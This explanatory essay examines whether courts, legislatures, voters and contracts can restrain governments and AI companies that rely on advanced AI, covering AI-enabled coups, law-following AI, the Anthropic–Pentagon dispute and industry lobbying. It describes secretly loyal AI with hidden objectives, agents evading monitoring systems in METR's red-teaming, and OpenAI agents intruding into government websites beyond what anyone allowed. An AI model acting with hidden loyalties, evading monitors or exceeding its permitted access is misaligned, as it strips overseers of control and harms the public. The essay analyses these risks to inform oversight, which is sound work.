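The argument that people will lose power depends on AI replacing much of human work. Past machines did not reduce labour's importance overall. Kulveit and colleagues reported in January 2025 that payments for labour had stayed at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, even as electricity and computers spread. People generally moved to other work when machines took over their tasks. But the 60 per cent figure mostly describes years when no machine could do general office work, so it is weak evidence about what will happen if AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones.

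Workers could also lose influence while becoming richer. If an economy grew from 100 to 200 and total pay rose from 60 to 80, workers would earn a third more, but their share of total income would fall from 60 to 40 per cent. The income of everyone else, mainly owners of capital, would triple from 40 to 120. Kulveit and colleagues call losing influence while growing richer "relative disempowerment", and expect that prosperity might hide it. Sharing out capital could keep more income with ordinary people, even if their work became less important.

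How far wages fall depends on whether AI can eventually do every task. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In another version, automation advances quickly but then stops, leaving some tasks that only people can do, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

*The Intelligence Curse* itself gives reasons to expect slower change. Regulation, trade unions, high costs and sceptical managers could delay AI adoption, and some senior jobs depend on prestige or personal relationships. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', and notes that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. People would keep much of their implicit influence if progress stalled while organisations still needed most of them.

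A slower transition could give institutions time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and tracking how much influence people still have. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because organisations have a reason to evade any rule that makes them give up useful AI. A country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind others.

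They also warn that correcting one imbalance can create another. If a government taxed AI profits heavily and paid everyone a generous income, people would depend less on companies. But they would depend on the government for nearly everything, and the government would no longer need their taxes. How well the remedy works could depend on whether voters can still remove the government.

Madison would have expected people in power to resist losing it, which is a strong reason to doubt that checks will fade away. But these people may defend only their own positions. A legislator whose party gains from the president's AI, or from an AI company's political spending, has less reason to object. If the change is gradual, there may also never be a clear moment to resist.

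Which jobs AI replaces matters more to a government's dependence on its people than how many it replaces. Soldiers, police and senior officials are a small part of the workforce in most countries, but they can stop a government from using force against everyone else by refusing to take part. AI could remove this check by replacing them, even if most other people kept their jobs. Drago and Laine think robots are further off than AI that can do office work, so soldiers and police may be among the last people a government could do without.

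## Can existing checks restrain a government that runs on AI?

A leader could start using AI to escape checks and balances long before robots can replace soldiers, because many of the people who can refuse a leader's orders work in offices. In October 1973, US president Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss a prosecutor who was investigating the president. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon resigned the following August. Davidson and colleagues give this as an example of officials restraining a leader by refusing to comply. If AI had done the attorney general's work and obeyed, nobody would have resigned, and there might have been no outcry.

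### What a leader could do with AI

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes "autocratisation", in which political leaders use AI to entrench their power, for example by using surveillance and law enforcement against the opposition. These leaders may have won fair elections.

In a scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch and put the president's instructions first, with only minimal checks that those instructions are legal. The media object and some officials resign, but the president continues, and the courts allow it under pressure. A president could defend each step as a way to make government cheaper and faster. The change would be most dangerous in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

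AI could also carry out surveillance. Suppose a government wanted to listen to ten minutes of conversation a day from each of 10 million people. This would take about 208,000 listeners working eight hours a day, and any of them could leak the programme or refuse to continue. If AI could process ten minutes of speech for one cent, the same work would cost $100,000 a day, and a few hundred people could handle what it flagged.

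Much of what a leader did with AI might be legal. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. For example, a tax agency with only enough staff to audit 1 per cent of taxpayers could use AI to audit every donor to the opposition, while still auditing only 1 per cent of the president's supporters. A judge reviewing these audits one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. The abuse would show only in the overall pattern, which a court could see only if it had the agency's records.

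### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could make coups more likely in three ways, even in established democracies.

**AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader.** Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because people will press for systems that obey the law. But leaders can use their authority to push for obedience, especially in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers as tensions with a rival country rise. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. A leader might not need to control the whole army to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.

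**AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone.** A system might pass every test and still work for the head of the company that built it, or for a government official. If developers use such a system to build the next generation, it could pass the loyalty on, eventually to the systems that run an army. Auditors' ability to detect a hidden loyalty may depend on what they are allowed to see. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), teams with access to a model's training data found the hidden objective researchers had given it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

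**A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI.** The report uses a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to do about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an expert-level system. A president with exclusive access to them would have far more help with strategy, law and hacking than any opponent.

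More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies, which is some reason for calm. Davidson and colleagues say that all three dangers require far more capable AI than existed in April 2025, when they wrote. The first two also require governments and armies to have handed important work to AI. Democracies have weakened more often through elected leaders removing checks step by step, as in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland, than through coups. AI could help with this sooner than with a military coup.

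### Why heads of government may be the larger danger

In the judgement of one author, nonplus, there is a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future if superintelligence arrives this century and AI is obedient. Someone who gave those two conditions together only a 50 per cent chance would get about 12 per cent overall from the same reasoning.

The two largest routes to this outcome both involve a head of government. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Better courts and legislatures in the democracies would do little to prevent this, since the autocrat doesn't answer to them. Stronger checks could even make it more likely if they slowed AI development there.

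In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. A company's leader acting alone would have to get past the government, which is why nonplus puts that danger at only about 8 per cent. In a partnership, the company no longer has to fear the government, and the government gets AI it may not have been able to build itself.

The reasoning is plausible, but it depends on a government noticing a dangerous company in time. If governments are slow to understand what AI companies can do, the 8 per cent estimate is too low.

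### Five remedies and how a leader could undo them

Davidson and colleagues propose versions of all five remedies in this table. Most need someone other than the leader to enforce them, and a determined leader could try to get around each one.

| Remedy | Who would enforce it | How a leader could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Developers, auditors, and legislatures that set rules for government purchases | Have the system retrained, buy a different one, or change the law |
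| Strong AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | Legislatures, through their control of budgets | Keep the best systems or the government's records secret |
| A ban on using government AI for party advantage | Courts and inspectors who can read the records | Dismiss the inspectors, or present the abuse as ordinary law enforcement |
| Military AI from several suppliers, with command divided among several people | Legislatures and senior officers | Declare an emergency and bypass the usual chain of command |
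| Limits on use in developers' contracts | The developers | Find another supplier or punish the company |

They acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but still think the protections would help. Some leaders may never plan a coup but would take an easy opportunity for one, so removing the opportunity could prevent many attempts. Powerful people also have a reason to support the protections now, while nobody knows who will be able to seize power later. Leaders have sometimes restrained themselves. George Washington chose not to seek a third term as president, and most later presidents followed his example before the constitution required it.

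A reader commenting on a post by Davidson and colleagues describes a more cynical outcome, in which leaders use the danger of a coup to justify putting their allies in charge of AI companies. This would ensure that anyone who seized power was on their side. A remedy that gives the government more control over AI developers could therefore make it easier for the two to partner.

### AI that obeys the law

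*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It focuses on agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and could therefore do things that would be crimes if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government gives an agent any official power, it should verify that the agent will obey the law even when someone instructs it not to.

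Laws normally place duties on people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel in Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality.

It is harder to say what such an agent should do when people disagree about the law. Suppose a president orders an agent to stop counting votes in one region, and the president's lawyers call the order legal but a court calls it illegal. An agent that follows the lawyers is little better than one that is loyal to the president. The remedy restrains the president only if the agent follows the court, so someone has to decide before a crisis whose interpretation the agent will follow.

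An official could also lie to the agent. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to know less about their situation than people would, and so to be easier to fool. A police officer ordered to arrest legislators could turn on the news or call a colleague, but an AI system might have only the information its operators gave it, which could include a forged emergency decree.

A law-following agent can still help a government target opposition donors, because it will carry out every tax audit ordered against them if each one is legal. This is why Davidson and colleagues also want a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. But training a system to recognise a partisan purpose is much harder than training it to recognise a forbidden act, because whether an audit is fair can depend on whom else the agency audits.

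A leader who controls the AI system may be able to retrain it so that it no longer obeys the law. To make this harder, Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing the development work between teams and having several people review every piece of code. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, keep copies in several places, and check regularly that the model still matches the fingerprint. These measures would expose tampering only if the people who ran the checks did not answer to the leader.

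Davidson and colleagues also suggest that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could have some of the effect of the 1973 resignations, which alerted the country even though the officials who refused to fire the prosecutor couldn't save his job.

### AI for the other branches, and divided command

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, was enthusiastic about giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. *Liberty by Design* similarly argues that legislatures and courts will need AI themselves to keep up their oversight, with people still in charge. It argues that better laws won't be enough to control an executive branch that has superintelligence.

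AI would help the other branches most where they now lack staff. A legislative committee with a dozen employees can't read a million government decisions, but AI could read them all and look for patterns such as bias in tax audits. If the government refused to hand over the decisions, though, a better model wouldn't help, and the committee would have to go to court.

Two branches of government can have the same AI model and still be unequal. If the executive could afford to run a million copies and the legislature a thousand, the executive could produce new programmes much faster than the legislature could examine them. Checking a programme often takes less work than creating one, so the legislature might not need a million copies, but its budget would need to grow with the executive's.

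Buying military AI from several suppliers, as proposed, lowers the chance that all the systems are compromised but raises the chance that at least one is. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each has a 10 per cent chance, independently of the others, of selling systems that are secretly loyal to someone plotting a coup. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single supplier. Using several suppliers makes a country safer if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones, but could make it less safe if a third of the army is enough to seize the capital before the rest can respond.

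The suppliers may not be independent either. Davidson and colleagues warn that several defence companies could build their systems with AI from the same developer, and so share its flaws.

### When a developer refused the government

Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that a government would find some limits hard to remove because they are written into contracts, which it can't change alone. A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department tested this in 2026.

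Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

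The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, which reached different results. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). This ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

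The contract restrained the government in one sense, because the Pentagon could not make Anthropic drop its limits. But the Pentagon could stop using Claude and make refusal expensive for Anthropic. A developer's limits therefore restrain a government only if developers of equally good models insist on the same limits, or if replacing the model is slow and costly.

The courts also took longer than the Pentagon. The 180 days, counted from the order of 6 March, ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

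The majority's reasoning could cause problems for law-following AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. A developer that trained its models to refuse illegal orders would also be building in refusals the Pentagon could not control, and a future government might call this a security risk too.

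The Pentagon, however, asked for access for all *lawful* purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses whether or not they were lawful. A system that refused only illegal orders would fit the Pentagon's stated demand, as long as both sides agreed on who decides what is legal. But it would not stop mass surveillance that the law allowed.

### Courts, states and elections so far

People who trust existing institutions can point out that these institutions still work. A court ruled against the Pentagon in August, while the dispute was ongoing. In November, the president's party lost the midterm elections despite its lead in AI-generated advertisements. The election result is weak evidence, however, because the advertisements may never have been a real advantage.

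Federalism gives a president less to take over. American states run their own elections and have their own courts, police and taxes. A president who put obedient AI into every federal office would still have to deal with fifty state governments run by other people. This protection is weaker in countries where the national government runs the police and the elections.

Checks can also recover. Poland's governing party, which had weakened the country's courts, lost its majority in the 2023 election. People still counted the votes and handed over the offices, and many of them did not owe their jobs to the party. A government that had given this work to AI systems it controlled might have been harder to remove.

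AI can also help people resist a government. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), AI has helped authoritarian leaders repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but it has also helped activists organise and made it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. These benefits may protect people less where the government can cut off their access to AI, or where exposing a scandal no longer harms the government.

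All these tests involved governments that still relied on people for nearly everything they did. They show that courts and voters can restrain a government that uses some AI, which is encouraging for the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about a government whose offices, police and army run on AI.

Elections could also continue without restraining anyone. In her interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which voters grow rich and elect whoever offers them the most material benefits. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes, without cancelling an election or defying a court. Checks still work if voters and judges can change decisions that the people in power care about. The dispute with Anthropic is mixed evidence that they can, because the company won in California but the Pentagon could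 still keep Claude out of its systems under a different law.

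## Can existing checks restrain an AI company?

The Pentagon could remove Claude partly because other companies sell models that are about as good. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that this may not last, and that a company without close rivals could become a threat even to the US government.

### How a lead of months could become a very large lead

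The leading AI companies are only a few months apart, and Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. But these companies use AI to develop better AI. If this speeds up their research enormously, a lead of a few months will put a company much further ahead than it does now.

Suppose AI abilities double every year on some scale. A company with a four-month lead is then about 1.3 times as capable as its closest rival. If abilities later double every month, the same lead makes the company 16 times as capable.

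Cotra expects governments to rely increasingly on AI to protect them from other AI. If one company were far ahead, only its systems could offer that protection, so the police and the army would depend on it completely. A chief executive who had trained those systems to take his or her orders could then control both forces. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

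Cotra acknowledges that much depends on how fast AI research accelerates. If a shortage of chips or electricity holds it back, rivals have more time to catch up, for example by hiring the leader's staff. Keeping several companies equally capable would also prevent the problem, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two other rules:

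1. Companies must sell any model that they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it.
2. Companies must train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and have controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently.

The first rule would stop a company from having the best AI to itself, but it could also spread dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. A company could also obey the rule and still keep most of its advantage by using far more computing power to run copies for itself than for its customers.

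The second rule applies law-following AI to the companies that build it. Its weak point is the secret training. Cotra says both rules would need a third party to check that companies comply.

### Would a government notice in time?

The usual reply to Cotra is that governments can stop a company. They have police, courts and armies, and data centres are large and need a lot of electricity. This is why nonplus gives a low estimate for a company's leader acting alone. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thinks governments are much more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies than to be overpowered by them.

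But a government can stop only what it knows about, and some incidents in 2026 suggest that it may find out too late. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. In June another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

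Nobody had planned these intrusions, and a company trying to hide something would be harder to catch. But a company that wanted to overpower a state would need to do far more than enter a few websites. It would probably need factories, suppliers and many employees, any of whom could reveal the plan. The reply to Cotra is therefore strong while companies need many people, but weaker if AI can do most of their work.

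### Competition

The best models from two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were roughly tied in late 2026, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. Customers who distrust one company can therefore still go to another.

Competition can also make companies less careful. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned their managers that the company was not monitoring new models well enough during testing. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

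If one company did pull ahead, competition law might do little to restrain it. In the United States, a monopoly is legal if the company gained it by offering something better and not by shutting out its rivals. A company that pulled ahead through its own research might never break the law.

Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, and in September 2025 declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had started to compete with search engines. Two months later, another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to break up Meta.

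The FTC is investigating AI companies over harm to consumers, not competition. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, and the agency plans to make executives testify. Existing law can therefore force the companies to disclose some information, though in this case only after the incidents.

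### What Congress has and hasn't done

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of which aim to reduce AI's harms. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

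This may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Their leaders have called for a law on AI, but the White House may resist one (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Some of the proposals would also remove rules. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congressman Sam Liccardo proposes that a centre in the Commerce Department define the industry's best safety practices. A company whose model met those standards for one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, would not be liable under state law for that risk.

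A single national standard is easier to follow than fifty different ones, and it could be stricter than most of them. But Congress could remove the state laws before it writes the federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed framework on this ground. The framework describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes the tests, the thresholds or who would do the assessing.

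### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026). Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

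The waiting period would directly slow the process that worries Cotra, in which each model helps build the next. If a company needed 30 days to build each model, it could build about 12 in a year. With a 90-day wait before each one, it could build about three, which would give governments and rivals more time to react. But the rule would help only if someone could check what companies do with their models internally, and if foreign companies waited too.

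David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The charge is partly plausible. A rule that resembles what Anthropic already does will cost Anthropic less than its rivals, and large companies can afford lawyers and testers more easily than small ones. But Anthropic's proposal from June would have applied only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only to models above a certain size (Quartz, 2026), so it would have exempted most start-ups. A waiting period would also set back the leading companies most, including Anthropic. A rule can benefit Anthropic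 and still protect the public, so its content is a better guide to its merit than its proposer's motives.

### The pledge at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball calls a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories included Amodei, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

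Under a voluntary agreement, the companies are to adopt internal controls, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Some companies already did some of this. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

Görgen's main objection is that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the pledge. An auditor who found something alarming would tell the board, which could choose not to act. For now, the pledge therefore depends on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to restrain. The text leaves room for turning the steps into law later, and a board that has ignored a written warning may be easier to sue.

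Görgen also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a standards body of their own, which they plan to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies should report incidents.

### Outside evaluators

Companies have recently given some outsiders much closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

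OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR's first reports under close access were critical. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI did not monitor any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

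METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with harmful goals of their own) was low as of July 2026. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

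These reviews show that outsiders can find serious problems, publish them and get at least some of them fixed. But the reviewers were looking for AI that disobeys the company, while Cotra's second rule requires someone to look for AI that obeys the chief executive too well. If METR can't rule out disobedience, it would probably struggle to rule out excessive obedience, especially if the company were trying to hide it.

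Anthropic compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside banks. A bank can't remove its examiners because the law gives them the right to be there, whereas METR has access because the companies agreed to it.

### Who can remove the people in charge?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual structures meant to keep their leaders from thinking only of profit. A nonprofit foundation appoints and can replace OpenAI's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

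In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but refusing to reinstate him could have destroyed the company they were responsible for.

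The employees decided the outcome because OpenAI could not replace them. If AI did most of their work, a board could dismiss a popular leader more easily. But employees would also have less influence to stop a dangerous one.

At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares can choose a majority of the directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Görgen notes that the company wants a valuation above $2 trillion, while about 80 of the 261 pages in its prospectus describe risks, including catastrophic ones. Shareholders who buy at that valuation may not accept a trust that slows the company down.

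Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to read the auditor's reports under the White House pledge.

### What voters can stop

In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Anger over data centres also helped Democrats win in the midterms, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

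This is the clearest case so far of voters overruling the AI industry. In a ballot measure, people vote on a single issue, so a company can't win by backing a candidate whom they like for other reasons. AI also needs buildings and electricity, so it's hard for a company to get around a refusal in that place.

But a company needs only one place to say yes. Suppose it asks ten towns, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With twenty towns it is 88 per cent. Most towns never hold a vote, and those that do are probably the ones where opposition is strongest. Trump suggested that continued opposition would push data centres overseas or elsewhere. A town also can't decide what a company does with its AI once the data centre is built.

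### What the industry spends on lobbying

Lobbyists can talk to legislators every week in the years between elections. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. More than 3,500 people lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists (Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*). Many of them worked for companies outside the AI industry.

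In early 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on lobbying, which POGO calculates is 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

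These sums are small for the companies. A company planning to spend $10 billion on data centres could pay for all the AI lobbying of 2025 with 1.3 per cent of that money.

### What the industry spends on elections

Companies and their owners can also give unlimited amounts to super PACs, groups that campaign for or against candidates but are not allowed to coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Most of the money came from two rival networks.

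Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. By April it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic announced $20 million in February for a related nonprofit (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections (Sledge, 2026).

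The table shows how some of the candidates fared. The figures come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The two sources differ slightly on South Carolina.

| Race | Groups that want lighter rules | Groups that want stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
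| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | $0.6 million against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $1.6 million for Manny Rutinel or against his opponent | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $1 million for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

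Spending did not reliably win seats for either side. Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, lost even though his supporters spent almost twice as much as his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In Utah, a Republican who attacked the AI industry's money in his campaign won a state senate seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

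But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so most Republicans in close races would probably have lost regardless of who supported them. This makes it hard to tell from the results how many votes the money changed.

### Does money win elections or buy access?

Political scientists have long found it difficult to show that campaign spending wins many votes, because strong candidates attract more donations and would often have won anyway. The economist Steven Levitt addressed this problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994) by comparing elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that changes in their spending made very little difference to the result.

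There is better evidence that money gets donors a hearing. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local people who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but it gives donors a chance to make their case.

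The AI industry's spending seems aimed more at gaining access to politicians than at changing election results. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the same pattern in the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC gave fairly small sums to candidates certain to win. This rewarded loyal politicians and let the group boast of a 92 per cent success rate. In competitive races, its candidates won 10 out of 18.

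Money can also work as a threat. Leading the Future started with about $100 million, enough for 12 campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. But all 535 members of Congress could worry about being targeted, so a fund can influence many more politicians than it could afford to oppose. The threat is weaker after an election in which the money mostly failed.

Voters can punish a politician for taking the industry's money only if they know about it. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that presented the congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. A group in the Leading the Future network spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won his primary. Sledge reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. Citation Needed says the network's affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

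This kind of spending may matter more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. The cryptocurrency groups did best there. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries, $30.8 million went to winners.

Public First's spending shows that some of the money is now on the side of regulation, although an advocate of regulation quoted by POGO says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But much of the money for stronger rules also comes from people who grew rich from AI. An idea that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI's investors like, such as a heavy tax on AI profits, might have no wealthy supporters.

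It is harder to say how much the money has already weakened the check that votes provide. Congress has passed little of what voters say they want, as one would expect if lobbying worked. But the president opposed most regulation, and the parties disagreed about state laws, so the bills might have stalled anyway. Under the model in which checks make politicians cheaper to buy, spending should rise as Congress gains power over AI, and the next two years will test this.

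### A state strong enough to stop a company

Almost every way to restrain AI companies gives the government more power over them. A government that can block a dangerous training run can also block a safe one because the company's leader has criticised the president. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic worry.

Leaving the law as it is doesn't solve the problem, because governments will then use whatever powers they already have. The Institute for Law & AI warns that officials could act under laws that weren't written for advanced AI, without giving the company due process. A new law could restrain both the government and the company if it stated what the government may do, on what evidence, and who can overrule its decisions.

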